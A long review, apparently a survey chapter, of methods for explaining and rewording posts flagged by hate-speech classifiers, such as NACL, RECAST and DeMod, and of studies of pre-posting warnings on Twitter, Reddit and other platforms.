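Kennedy and colleagues used the same importance scores to retrain their classifier. They listed 25 group terms and added a penalty whenever one of them had a large effect on the score:

total loss = classification loss + α × (sum of squared importance scores for group terms)

A larger α makes the penalty stronger. The researchers also tried simply removing the terms from every post. They tested each version on Gab posts and on the *New York Times* articles from their earlier test:

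| Version | F1 on Gab posts | Hateful posts found | News articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 66.8% | 22.2% |
| Group terms removed | 63.4 | 60.1% | 10.2% |
| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 69.5 | 69.0% | 16.8% |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 66.7 | 69.4% | 9.9% |

Removing group names from the text reduced wrong flags about as much as the strong penalty did, but it caused the classifier to miss more hate speech. Attacks on a group are hard to detect without the words that identify their target. The penalty leaves the names in place and makes the classifier less likely to flag a post because of them alone. It also needs only a list of names, while the training on human marks that seemed to reduce bias on HateXplain needs thousands of marked posts.

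Training used a penalty to push the importance scores of group terms towards zero, so low scores afterwards might only mean that the classifier had learned to satisfy the penalty. The fall in wrongly flagged news articles shows that its decisions changed too.

Retraining can also create new faults. After retraining, "muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking, and "poisoned" and "rotting" rose into the top twenty, which makes sense for a classifier that has learned to detect dehumanising language. But "stayed" also rose into the top twenty, climbing more than 5,600 places for no obvious reason. An auditor should repeat the audit on the retrained classifier.

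### Why an audit needs faithful highlights

Suppose a classifier flags any post that contains "[group]". An auditor examines four of its flags, once with accurate attributions and once with a span tagger:

| Flagged post | Attribution highlights | Span tagger highlights |
|---|---|---|
| People from [group] are vermin and should leave | "[group]" | "vermin", "should leave" |
| [group] leaders met the mayor today | "[group]" | Nothing |
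| My [group] neighbours brought us soup | "[group]" | Nothing |
| The museum has a new exhibition on [group] art | "[group]" | Nothing |

The attributions point to the group's name in every post. The tagger's list contains only "vermin", "should" and "leave". An auditor who mistook the list for the classifier's reasons would conclude that the classifier reacts to dehumanising language.

The three blank highlights might make the auditor suspicious, but they don't show whether the tagger missed something or the classifier flagged harmless posts. In longer posts, the tagger may also highlight a rude word that had nothing to do with the flag, so the auditor would not see a blank highlight at all.

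A platform can use both kinds of highlight if it keeps them separate. It could show moderators the tagger's spans to help them find the offending passage, and store the classifier's attributions with each flag for auditors.

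## How does a highlighted phrase become a suggested rewording?

A platform can automatically reword the phrases it highlights. NACL, the system built by Masud and colleagues, does this for flagged posts that it rates above 5 out of 10 for hatred. Its span tagger marks the hateful words, and BART, a language model that generates text, paraphrases each marked span. NACL replaces the original spans with the paraphrases and leaves the rest of the post unchanged. It then rates the new version in the same way, and the rating should be 5 or lower.

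Suppose an invented post, "People from [group] are vermin and should leave", gets a rating of 8. The tagger marks "vermin" and "should leave", and BART might reword the post as "People from [group] are unpleasant and should live elsewhere". If that version gets a 4, NACL has lowered the rating as intended.

The second rating is also used to train BART, through a reward R:

R = 5 − new rating

total loss = ℓ + (1 − R)

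Here ℓ measures how much BART's wording differs from a person's rewording of the same post. The goal of training is to minimize the total loss.

| New rating | R | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 − 4 = 1 | ℓ + (1 − 1) = ℓ |
| 7 | 5 − 7 = −2 | ℓ + (1 + 2) = ℓ + 3 |

The total loss simplifies to ℓ + new rating − 4, so each extra point of hatred adds 1 to the loss, whether the rating is above or below 5. Lowering the threshold to 3 would just add 2 to every loss. Yet the version with a threshold of 5 scored 82 out of 100 for overlap with the human rewordings, while the version with a threshold of 3 scored 59. Something other than this formula must explain the gap, perhaps that the threshold also decides which posts NACL rewrites. Masud and colleagues report no version trained without the reward, so it isn't clear how much the reward helps.

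The score of 82 also makes NACL's rewording look better than it is. NACL and the human writers both left most of each post unchanged, and that unchanged text accounts for much of the overlap.

### Less hateful, but still hateful

NACL aims to make a post less hateful, which doesn't mean free of hate. The human rewordings it learned from make this plain:

| Original | Human rewording | Hatred rating |
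|---|---|---|
| "This immigrant should be hung or shot!" | "This immigrant should be punished." | 8 → 4 |
| Hashtags demanding a border wall | "Ask them to leave the nation." | 8 → 4 |
| A joke that men "can't shoot" women | Men "can't speak to" women | 6 → 3 |

Masud and colleagues argue that pushing people to drop all hatred at once requires a big change in behaviour and may backfire. They see the milder version as a "stepping stone", which also gives the platform time to see whether the person improves. They accept that some people will keep spreading hate deliberately, and intend the tool for those who might change.

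The obvious objection is that the platform would be proposing hateful text. Someone who posts "This immigrant should be punished" at the platform's suggestion could reasonably assume that the platform approves of it. The platform would also struggle to justify removing a post it had suggested.

Masud and colleagues anticipate the complaint that the new text is still harmful, and reply that it should at least spread less. Their evidence is a prediction from a model they trained on Reddit data to estimate how many comments a post would receive, using features of its text such as readability and how positive or negative it sounds. The model predicted significantly fewer comments for the human rewordings than for the originals.

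Nobody posted both versions and counted the replies. The rewordings were milder by design, and the model's predictions depend partly on tone, so its lower predictions for them are not very surprising. The test also used rewordings written by people instead of NACL's. Even if the prediction is right, a post with few comments can still hurt the people who read it.

Hateful users could also misuse suggested rewordings to tone down their posts without the platform knowing, and Masud and colleagues share their paired posts only with researchers who ask for them.

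### How good are NACL's rewordings?

Twenty people rated rewordings from NACL and three other systems without knowing which system produced each one. The table includes two of the other three systems. The dictionary system replaces each hateful span with the rewording of the most similar span in the training data, and FGST adjusts the sentiment of a whole sentence.

| Version | Hatred (1–10) | Fluency (1–5) | Meaning kept (1–5) |
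|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 7.70 | – | – |
| Dictionary | 4.38 | 1.08 | 3.09 |
| FGST | 5.36 | 4.08 | 3.61 |
| NACL | 4.08 | 4.38 | 4.16 |

Simple replacement with a dictionary reduced hatred almost as much as NACL did, but the resulting sentences were barely readable. NACL's main advantage is that people could plausibly post its rewordings.

The results were worse on unfamiliar material, when the same raters judged rewordings of 100 posts from Reddit, Gab and Facebook. NACL's ratings for keeping the meaning fell to 1.92 on Reddit, 2.71 on Gab and 2.60 on Facebook. NACL probably made the posts milder by losing much of what they said, and an author is unlikely to accept a suggestion like that. Raters also had to lower the meaning rating if a rewording failed to reduce the hatred, but that probably wasn't why the ratings fell, because hatred averaged only about 3.2 on all three sites.

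Mistakes can start with the first rating. One post wished someone a happy birthday and added a slur. People rated its hatred at 8, but NACL rated it at 4 and so would have offered no suggestion. In another case, NACL replaced a slur with "Mexicans" but kept the statement calling them trash.

A milder version may also fail to clear the flag, since NACL's spans don't explain why the classifier flagged the post. If the classifier reacts mainly to "[group]", it will probably flag the author again, this time for wording the platform suggested, because NACL leaves the group's name in place.

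Masud and colleagues tested rewordings with three hate-speech classifiers, counting only posts that a classifier judged hateful both before and after rewording. The classifiers' average confidence that these posts were hateful fell by 0.03, 0.26 and 0.03. Such a fall is poor evidence of a good rewording, because DRG, an older rewriting system, produced larger falls with two of the three classifiers even though it belongs to a group of systems whose output was mostly junk.

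A platform can check a suggested rewording before showing it. *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (Lai-Lopez, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs a toxicity classifier on each rewording and rewrites the text again if the classifier gives it more than a 50 percent chance of being toxic. Running this check with the same classifier that flagged the original text would keep the platform from suggesting text that it would flag again.

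### Changing the words the classifier used

HCDIR, the system built by Singh and colleagues, rewrites words that its own classifier relied on. Its language model generates several versions, and HCDIR picks the one closest in meaning to the original.

That last step doesn't check whether the new version is milder. If one candidate replaces an insult with a neutral word and another replaces it with a similar insult, the second may well be chosen because it is closer to the original. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity measure doesn't gauge hatefulness.

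Three annotators rated how well 40 of the rewordings removed hatred, with average scores of 4.1, 4.2 and 3.8 out of 5. The method often failed when the hateful word came at the start of a sentence or when several hateful words appeared together. In one Hindi example, it replaced an abusive opening with another abusive expression.

*Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation* (2024) also uses a classifier's attributions to choose which words to change. The method needs no list of toxic words, and it can take context into account if the classifier does. The paper warns that an inaccurate classifier may give unreliable attributions, which would lead the method to rewrite the wrong words.

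### What do people change?

People who reword toxic comments nearly always change the words that a tagger would mark. Pavlopoulos and colleagues studied 2,778 toxic comments for which crowd workers had written civil versions. They ran their SpanBERT tagger on the originals afterwards, so its markings could not have guided the workers. The tagger found toxic spans in 1,354 comments, and in 1,348 of these the workers had changed every marked span.

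In most of the six exceptions, the worker changed the surrounding words instead. For example, "he's not that stupid" became "he's not stupid", which is arguably kinder although it keeps "stupid". NACL rewrites only the spans its tagger marks, so it could not make this edit if the tagger marked only "stupid".

The tagger still found a toxic span in 93 of the civil versions. Some were only slightly more civil than the originals, such as one that removed "freaking" but kept "narcissistic". In others, the tagger raised a false alarm. For example, one worker changed "total garbage" to "totally useless", and the tagger marked "useless" even though the comment was about the quality of some information.

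These figures support rewriting the marked words, but they don't show that doing so is enough. Pavlopoulos and colleagues did not measure how much the workers changed elsewhere in the comments. The tagger also found no toxic spans in the other 1,424 comments, about half the total, although a toxicity classifier gave them an average score of 0.80, compared with 0.94 for the comments with spans. People had managed to reword these comments, but a system like NACL would have had no span to work on.

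The researchers also tested two automatic rewriters on comments in which people had marked the toxic words. SED-T5 learned from about 2,200 pairs of toxic and civil comments, while CAE-T5 learned from millions of unpaired comments.

| Result | CAE-T5 | SED-T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed every marked span | 96.9% | 62.0% |
| Changed every marked span, and a classifier judged the result non-toxic | 92.0% | 54.7% |
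| Similarity to the original, out of 100 | 34.5 | 82.1 |

The last row shows that CAE-T5 often invented content. This helps explain why it looks much better in the rows above, since a program that replaces most of a comment will replace the toxic words too. The second row shows that changing the marked words doesn't always make a comment civil.

Some posts have no civil version with the same meaning. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to reword toxic text in 15 languages. For the Japanese part, an annotator considered 3,488 sentences and could reword only 600. Some of the rest weren't toxic, but most were entirely toxic.

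For French, the organisers first used a language model to remove sentences it judged impossible to reword without drastically changing the content. In one collection, it rejected about half of the most toxic sentences and 22 percent of the less toxic ones. Scores in this competition are therefore weak evidence of performance on the worst posts.

This is a serious problem for hate speech, where hatred is often the entire message. The statement that people from [group] should die has no polite equivalent. A system can either change the message, as when "hung or shot" became "punished", or advise the author not to post. Advising against posting seems better, and it doesn't require any rewording.

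### Do language models still need marked words?

Language models can reword a post without a separate tagger, but marked words might still improve the result. Agarwal and colleagues tried four prompts on the posts behind NACL. One prompt gave the model three examples of hateful posts with milder versions. Another gave the same examples but listed the hateful spans in each before the rewording. The table shows the results for GPT-3.5:

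| Examples in the prompt | Similarity to human rewording | Fall in toxicity score | Judged non-toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without spans listed | 0.653 | 0.419 | 91% |
| With spans listed | 0.680 | 0.373 | 86% |

Listing the spans in the examples brought the model's rewordings slightly closer to what people wrote but left more toxicity in them. This is only an indirect test, because the model did not see the spans in the post it had to reword.

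Annotators preferred GPT-3.5's rewordings to people's, but the prompt for those rewordings didn't list the hateful spans. GPT-3.5's versions scored 4.47 out of 5 for reducing hatred, compared with 3.50 for the human versions. The comparison is a little unfair to the humans, who were only trying to make each post less hateful, while the prompt asked GPT-3.5 to remove the hatred if it could.

Without examples, GPT-3.5 sometimes reversed the author's opinion. One post said that Islam should not be accepted in the author's country. Given only a description of the task, the model wrote a short lecture that ended by calling for "understanding and acceptance". With examples, it wrote that there were "concerns about its acceptance in our country". The author might consider posting this version, but surely not the lecture. In this case, examples prevented the reversal even without listed spans.

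A more direct test appeared in May 2026. El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Comparable Toxicity Lexicons in Prompt Instructions for Multilingual Text Detoxification*, gave language models toxic sentences in 15 languages. Half the time, the prompt also named the toxic words, which a program had found by checking the sentence against a word list. These are the average results for GPT-4.1-mini, on scales from 0 to 1:

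| Measure | Words not named | Words named |
|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Similar in meaning to the original | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Overlap with a human rewording | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Joint score | 0.33 | 0.41 |

The joint score multiplies the other three measures for each sentence and averages the results. It rose because the model kept more of the original, which outweighed the extra toxicity. An author may prefer the version that stays closer to the original, but the people it insults may not.

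The prompt that named the words also included an instruction to keep the meaning and style, while the other had only an instruction to detoxify the sentence. The extra instruction alone could have made the rewordings more similar to the originals, so a fair comparison would include it in both prompts.

The models that El Attar and colleagues trained on pairs of toxic and civil sentences provide better evidence, because they had already learned how much of a sentence to preserve. Naming the toxic words raised the joint score from 0.26 to 0.35 for mT5, an older model, and from 0.42 to 0.45 for the best version of the stronger Aya-101. Toxicity fell and similarity rose for both, so naming the words probably helped.

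The benefit depended heavily on the language:

| GPT-4.1-mini, joint score | Words not named | Words named |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| German | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Arabic | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Japanese | 0.28 | 0.46 |

Naming the words made almost no difference in English, presumably because GPT-4.1-mini recognised English swear words without help. That model is well behind those of late 2026, so the gains in other languages may be smaller now.

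The joint score is also a crude measure. When one model removed the swear word from a sentence calling planet Earth crazy, its output scored 0.0014, even though it differed from the human version only by a full stop. El Attar and colleagues recommend adding human ratings in future work.

More importantly, the test was about profanity. Its "toxic" sentences include one in which someone swears while saying how much they love a film, and most of the matches with the word lists were a few common swear words. A list like this might miss "vermin" and would almost certainly miss "should leave", so we can't tell from the results whether marking such phrases would improve a rewording of hate speech.

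In the 2025 competition, Lai-Lopez and colleagues put tags around listed toxic words and told their model to pay special attention to them. They finished ninth with a score of 0.612, but their system also used extra training and the second round of rewriting, so its rank doesn't show what the tags contributed.

When the hatred is implicit, describing what makes a text toxic may work better than marking words. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024) covers nine languages and uses such descriptions to guide a model's step-by-step reasoning before the model rewrites the text.

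A capable model probably needs little help finding the offensive words in explicit English hate speech. Marked spans may still be useful for limiting its edits, so that the author gets back a recognisable post. A platform could also let the model reword the post first and then highlight the differences, so that the author sees exactly what the suggestion changes.

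## Do warnings, highlights and suggestions make posts less hateful?

The best evidence on how authors respond to prompts before posting comes from Twitter, where a plain warning led to slightly fewer offensive replies. Nobody has shown that highlighting words adds to that effect. In the one study that compared comments edited with and without highlights and suggestions, people judged the comments edited with these aids to be more toxic.

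### A warning with no marked words

Twitter's warning was a pre-posting prompt, a message that asked users to reconsider when they clicked to send a reply that a classifier had labelled offensive. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) tested it on 219,052 users over six weeks in early 2021, with half chosen at random to see the prompts. The prompt displayed the draft, asked whether the user wanted to review it, and offered buttons to edit, delete or send it. The paper doesn't mention marking any words, so users apparently had to work out for themselves what the problem was.

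The classifier was meant to detect threats, sexual harassment and attacks on individuals, which only partly overlap with hate speech. Five annotators read each of 1,929 replies it had flagged, and at least three of the five judged the reply toxic in 95 percent of cases.

Of every 100 prompted replies, users sent 69 unchanged, revised 22 and cancelled 9. The researchers then compared the original and final versions of 100 revised replies:

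| What the user changed | Share of revisions |
|---|---|
| Removed profanity or another attack | 37% |
| Nothing of substance | 23% |
| Disguised a profanity, for example with asterisks | 18% |
| Abbreviated a profanity | 9% |
| Replaced one attack with another | 9% |
| Added an attack | 3% |

Only the revisions in the top row made a reply less offensive. They were about 8 of every 100 prompted replies. Counting the 9 cancellations as well, the prompt stopped or softened roughly 17 in 100. Some of the softened replies were still offensive. When other annotators read 1,113 revised replies without seeing the originals, a majority judged only 34 percent of them not toxic.

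Over the whole experiment, users who got prompts sent 6.4 percent fewer offensive replies than the others, an average of 5.80 each instead of 6.20. They didn't send significantly fewer replies in total, so the prompts don't seem to have discouraged people from replying altogether. The effect is smaller than 17 percent at least partly because most offensive replies didn't trigger a prompt. Users in the prompted group wrote only about two replies each that qualified for a prompt, and Twitter prompted nobody more than twice a day.

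Even the 6.4 percent may be a little too high. The researchers counted offensive replies with the same classifier and threshold that triggered the prompts. When they read revisions themselves, they treated a disguised profanity as being as offensive as the original, but the classifier may have given it a lower score, which would have counted as an improvement.

The prompts also seem to have affected what people wrote next. Users who got them were 4.3 percent less likely to write a second qualifying reply and 12.9 percent less likely to write a fifth. But they kept getting prompts, so we can't tell whether the change would have lasted without them. Other people's answers to the prompted replies were also slightly less likely to be offensive (2.9 percent, compared with 3.1 percent in the control group).

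Users cancelled 11 percent of replies at their first prompt and a smaller share at each later one. People who often wrote offensive replies responded to their first prompt about as well as people who wrote only one. Katsaros and colleagues suggest changing the prompt's wording or design from time to time to keep users' attention.

### Naming the rule

Twitter's prompt gave no specific reason, but Reddit's Post Guidance can give one because moderators write the rules it enforces. Each rule requires or forbids certain words or patterns, such as r/AskReddit's rule that a title must end with a question mark. Someone who breaks a rule while drafting sees a message, and the rule can also stop them from submitting the post.

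In *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024) studied 97,616 people who started drafting posts in 33 subreddits. They turned Post Guidance on for a random half and followed everyone for 28 days. People with the feature submitted 13 percent fewer posts but had 5.8 percent more posts that stayed up. The share of submitted posts that stayed up rose from 43 to 53 percent. Reddit's automatic filter removed 35 percent fewer posts and comments, and the posts received more comments and upvotes.

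Human moderators removed about as much as before. The researchers suspect that some people gave up on posts that broke the rules, while others changed theirs just enough to pass the automatic check, leaving moderators to catch them, and that these two effects cancelled out. As evidence, they report that among people who submitted at least one post, those with the feature had 17.7 percent more removals by moderators.

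That comparison isn't random, though, because the feature affected who posted. People who still posted with it on contributed on 29.5 percent more days, and this extra activity could lead to more removals even if nobody was dodging the rules.

Post Guidance shows that people will fix a post when they know exactly what is wrong with it. But most of its success probably comes from rules that are easy to obey, such as the one about question marks. The researchers acknowledge that a rule like "Be kind" is hard to turn into a text pattern, and a ban on contempt for a group would be just as hard.

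### Does the design of the warning matter?

Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues (2024), in *Key to Kindness*, built a phone keyboard that checked messages with Perspective API. They asked 575 people in the UK to answer provocative messages in imitations of WhatsApp and Twitter. A control group got no warnings, and the others got one of eight versions, which combined three choices:

- **Timing:** the warning appeared during typing or after the person pressed send.
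- **Delay:** it either locked the keyboard or send button for 30 seconds or locked nothing.
- **Detail:** it said only that the message might be considered inappropriate, or also gave a percentage score.

The keyboard flagged 203 messages, and 62 percent of them had dropped below the toxicity threshold when sent. Average toxicity fell by 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no significant change in the control group. This result is much better than Twitter's, but the participants were in a study and had no real quarrel with anyone. The scores also came from Perspective, so they can't show whether a person would have found the new messages kinder.

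Adding the percentage score made no measurable difference, but each version had only about 25 flagged messages, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. No version highlighted words.

A warning during typing comes close to a highlight, because it appears just after the word that pushed the score over the threshold. Interviews with 17 participants suggested that this made it easier to see which part of the message was the problem. Without a delay, messages ended up 0.15 less toxic on the same scale when the warning came during typing than when it came after the user pressed send. With the 30-second delay, the timing of the warning made no significant difference.

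This isn't clear evidence that pointing to the word helps, because people may also be more willing to change a message before they have finished it. One interviewee said of finished messages, "it's like you've already committed to it".

The comparison also makes warnings during typing look more effective than they are, because the keyboard rechecked the message after every word. It could flag "I hate you" when the person was about to write "I hate you being so far away", and messages like this end up with low scores whether or not a warning appears.

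### RECAST, and writing for the filter

RECAST, the tool built by Wright and Shaikh, shows people more than a warning. Before designing it, the researchers surveyed 100 Americans with social media accounts. Among those who had lost posts, 52 percent said they often or always got feedback when a human moderator removed one, compared with 36 percent when an automated system did. Some respondents wanted something like a spellchecker that suggests other words. Others were hostile to any such tool because they feared censorship.

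The finished tool has three main features:

- **A score:** a bar at the top shows how likely the classifier thinks it is that the text is toxic, from 0 to 100, and changes as the author types.
- **Underlines:** every word has an underline, which is darker if the classifier pays more attention to the word.
- **Highlights with suggestions:** some words are yellow, and pointing at one brings up a list of alternatives. The author can swap in an alternative or delete the word.

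The tool highlights a word in yellow only if the word has an attention score above 0.2 and the tool can find a replacement that has a low toxicity score by itself and lowers the score of the whole comment. A slur with no milder equivalent could therefore get a dark underline but no highlight.

Wright and Shaikh considered finding the toxic words with integrated gradients but chose attention because it was faster. Attention took 99 milliseconds. Integrated gradients took 1,880, which is too slow for a display that changes with every edit. To check that they weren't losing quality, the researchers marked the toxic words in 50 comments themselves. The overlap with their marks was 0.87 for attention and 0.86 for integrated gradients, where 1 is the maximum.

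This check measures plausibility generously, because the researchers divided the number of shared words by the size of the smaller set. If they had marked five words and attention had picked only one of them, the overlap would be a perfect 1. The check doesn't show whether the underlined words caused the score. The yellow highlights are better evidence of that, because the tool marks a word only if replacing it changes the classifier's output in the right direction.

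To test RECAST, Wright and Shaikh asked 50 people to edit toxic comments from Wikipedia and Twitter. Each person edited four comments in an ordinary text editor, watched a video about RECAST, and edited four more with it. Another 1,458 people compared pairs of edits of the same comment without knowing which edits were made with RECAST.

The classifier still labeled 9.9 percent of the ordinary edits toxic, but only 2.4 percent of the RECAST edits. Human raters, however, found the RECAST edits more toxic on average than the ordinary ones. Both kinds of edit kept the original meaning about 60 percent of the time.

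Wright and Shaikh's explanation is that people with the tool were writing for the filter. For example, someone using it on the invented post "People from [group] are vermin and should leave" might change "vermin" to "unwelcome", see the bar drop, and stop, even though the new post is still hateful. Someone with an ordinary editor has no bar to watch and has to judge whether people would find the post acceptable, so they may well drop the whole claim.

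The ratings give this explanation some support. When people used RECAST, the comments that started out most toxic tended to remain the most toxic, as we would expect if people were making small changes to nasty comments. There was no such link without the tool. But the correlation with RECAST was weak (0.15, where 1 is perfect) and not statistically significant by the usual standard. People were also less likely to make milder comments worse when they used RECAST.

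Everyone in the experiment used the ordinary editor first, so the RECAST edits might have suffered because people were getting tired. The participants were also paid to edit strangers' comments, and might have cared more about the result if the comments had been their own. Still, the RECAST edits passed the classifier four times as reliably as those made in the ordinary editor but satisfied people less, which is a good reason not to judge rewording by a classifier's score.

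RECAST was better at helping people find flaws in the classifier. When asked what they had learned, many participants said that its scores depended more on individual words than on meaning. Some thought it misclassified slang as toxic. One participant tested a profane declaration of love for a friend, which scored 100 percent, and "I genuinely hope you just don't wake up tomorrow", which scored 2 percent.

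The results may not carry over to the worst hate speech. Wright and Shaikh added controls to stop people using RECAST on explicit hate speech or on comments that no edit could make acceptable. They also note that RECAST isn't suited to implicit hate, because its training data contained mostly explicit insults.

### Adding explanations and complete rewrites

RECAST suggests replacements for words and phrases. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built DeMod, a tool for the Chinese social network Weibo that can rewrite a whole post. They surveyed 493 people and interviewed 30 of them about what they wanted from such a tool. Interviewees wanted it to point out the offending words, explain the problem, and suggest wording that sounded like their own.

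DeMod uses ChatGPT to provide warnings, highlights and suggestions. In the researchers' demonstration, a draft post complains that some celebrities' fans bully female artists and calls the fans "repulsive". DeMod highlights "bully" and "repulsive" and explains that the post insults a group. It can also imitate how a particular person, such as a friend or parent, might react, based on that person's comments on the author's earlier posts. Its suggested rewrite calls the fans "troubling". The author can then edit the text, check it again or copy it into Weibo.

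To imitate the author's style, DeMod takes some of the author's harmless old posts and swaps in toxic words. It then shows ChatGPT the toxic and harmless versions of each post as examples of how this author would sound after a rewrite. Like NACL, it checks the result and rewrites the post again if it still seems toxic.

In an automatic test on 3,211 toxic posts, DeMod's detector classified only 170 as still toxic after rewriting. But the detector had classified 73.5 percent of posts correctly in an earlier test on the same collection, so passing it isn't strong evidence that a post is harmless. In RECAST, too, passing the classifier was much easier than satisfying people, which is another reason for doubt.

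Thirty-five Weibo users then tried DeMod for a week. On average, each checked about seven posts and asked for four or five rewrites. Most said they would accept its detection results, but only 45 percent rated its explanations as accurate. Seven users were unwilling to accept the rewrites. One complaint was that a rewrite could make a critical post neutral or even positive.

The study shows that many people liked the tool, as was also true of RECAST. But the study had no control group, and Li and colleagues don't report whether the participants' published posts became less toxic.

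Cheriyan, Savarimuthu and Cranefield built a similar tool for programmers' forums such as Stack Overflow, described in *Taming the Online Software Engineering Tongue* (October 2026). It draws dashed lines around offensive words, names the type of offence, such as racial abuse or swearing, and offers alternatives meant to preserve the writer's annoyance. If someone swears about an anonymous downvote, the tool might suggest calling it "pointless" instead.

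The tool uses LIME to choose up to five words to highlight, based on a real classifier's behaviour. However, for the more serious category of offence, a comment must also fail a check that uses a list of patterns and Perspective's score. The highlights can't show why a comment failed that check.

Cheriyan and colleagues conclude that their system is effective at reducing offensive language, but their evidence is a questionnaire answered by 30 people who tried it. They expect its suggestions to make people think twice, which is plausible but untested. Some participants wanted it to be faster, as a rewrite took 4.6 seconds on average.

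There still seems to be no published field trial that offered rewordings to people on a real platform and had readers judge what they posted. The large trials reported in 2026 tested other things:

- Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, worked with seven Reddit communities and invited people who had recently posted toxic content to talk to a chatbot. The experiment had 893 participants, and toxic behaviour did not change significantly over the following month compared with a control group.
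- *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. As the title indicates, filtering affected what people saw but not how they behaved.

Neither trial offered users help with a draft, so the results aren't evidence against offering it. They do suggest that habits are hard to change, and that platforms should expect most of a prompt's benefit to come from changes to the post it interrupts.

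### Does the highlight add anything to the warning?

None of these studies isolated the effect of highlights. The Twitter study compared showing a warning with showing none, and the Reddit study compared showing a message about a rule with showing no message. The keyboard experiment compared several warnings, but none had a highlight. RECAST's users got a score, underlines, highlights and suggestions all at once, while the comparison group got none of them. The studies of DeMod and the tool for programmers had no comparison group.

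This also means that RECAST's highlights may not have caused its disappointing result. The score bar seems a more likely cause, because it shows people when they can stop editing. The suggestions may also have encouraged people to replace one word when they should have rethought the sentence. Highlights without a score or suggestions would leave more of the decision to the author, and might work better.

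Highlighting could also work less well than a plain warning if users overlook the words that aren't highlighted, as Carton and colleagues suspect their participants did. For example, someone might replace the highlighted word "vermin" and not notice "should leave".

A platform could test this by randomly assigning authors whose drafts a classifier flags to see nothing, a warning, a warning with highlighted words, or a warning with highlighted words and a suggested rewording. A fifth group could see a warning with random words highlighted, to check whether the choice of words matters. Members of the targeted groups should then rate the published posts without knowing what the authors saw. The platform should also count cancelled posts, since giving up on a hateful post is often the best outcome.

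Such an experiment would have to be large, but it would be feasible. Suppose a plain warning stops or softens 17 percent of flagged posts, as Twitter's did, and adding a highlight raises this to 19 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the platform would need about 5,800 posts in each group. The prompted half of Twitter's experiment produced about 5,000 qualifying replies a day.

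### Objections to intervening before posting

Many people find these tools patronising. One person who tried Warner and colleagues' keyboard called it "nannying", and another felt it was acting as judge, jury and executioner. A third asked whose opinion his percentage score was, and named several newspapers whose readers would disagree. People may especially resent a warning when they are answering abuse. One interviewee complained of being abused by people who got away with it because they hadn't used any rude words.

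The usual reply is that the author can ignore the warning. That is convincing for Twitter's prompt, which took one click to dismiss, but less convincing for a tool that locks the keyboard for 30 seconds. Platforms could also let users choose and control the help they get before posting, as Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues (2026) propose in *Improving social media for democratic discourse*. But the people who switch it on will probably be those who need it least.

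A more serious worry is that these tools will push everyone towards the same bland style. If a classifier mistakes slang for hostility, people who use that slang will get more warnings, and the suggestions will push them to write like someone else. Reclaimed slurs are a particular problem. *Ignorance is not Bliss* (Heung, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) asked 23 disabled people about tools that would filter or rephrase ableist comments for the reader. Participants doubted that AI could recognise ableism accurately and worried that it would filter out posts containing reclaimed words. They preferred content warnings, which let readers decide whether to look.

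An unnecessary warning does less harm than an unnecessary removal, because the author can still post. But the same people may get unnecessary warnings repeatedly. Imitating the author's style, as DeMod does, might make the suggestions less bland, but it can't fix a classifier that wrongly flags posts. Before launching such a tool, a platform should check how often it interrupts harmless posts in different dialects, and drop or retrain the classifier if the rates differ widely.

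Suggestions can also make people doubt each other. One of Warner and colleagues' interviewees said that if someone suddenly became polite during an argument, she would suspect that the keyboard had suggested the wording. Another would take an insult more seriously if he knew the sender had ignored a warning. Such doubt seems a small drawback if the alternative is receiving the insult, though it may matter more between friends than between strangers.

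Any tool that shows authors how to satisfy a filter can also help people get hateful posts past it.

Finally, checking a draft means reading something that the author may never send. Warner and colleagues found that people sometimes type an angry message to relieve their feelings and then delete it. A keyboard that checks every word as someone types would send those messages to an outside service. DeMod needs even more information, because it reads the author's old posts and, if asked to imitate a friend, the friend's comments. Li and colleagues describe asking for the author's permission but don't mention asking for the friend's.

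Platforms can avoid much of this by checking a draft only when the author presses send and by not storing abandoned drafts. Running the classifier on the phone would be better still, since the draft would never have to leave it. Warner and colleagues could not run a suitable model on a phone at the time of their study, which is one reason they used simulated conversations. Waiting until the author presses send may make the warning less effective, but there is little evidence for that, and for private messages the gain in privacy is probably worth it.
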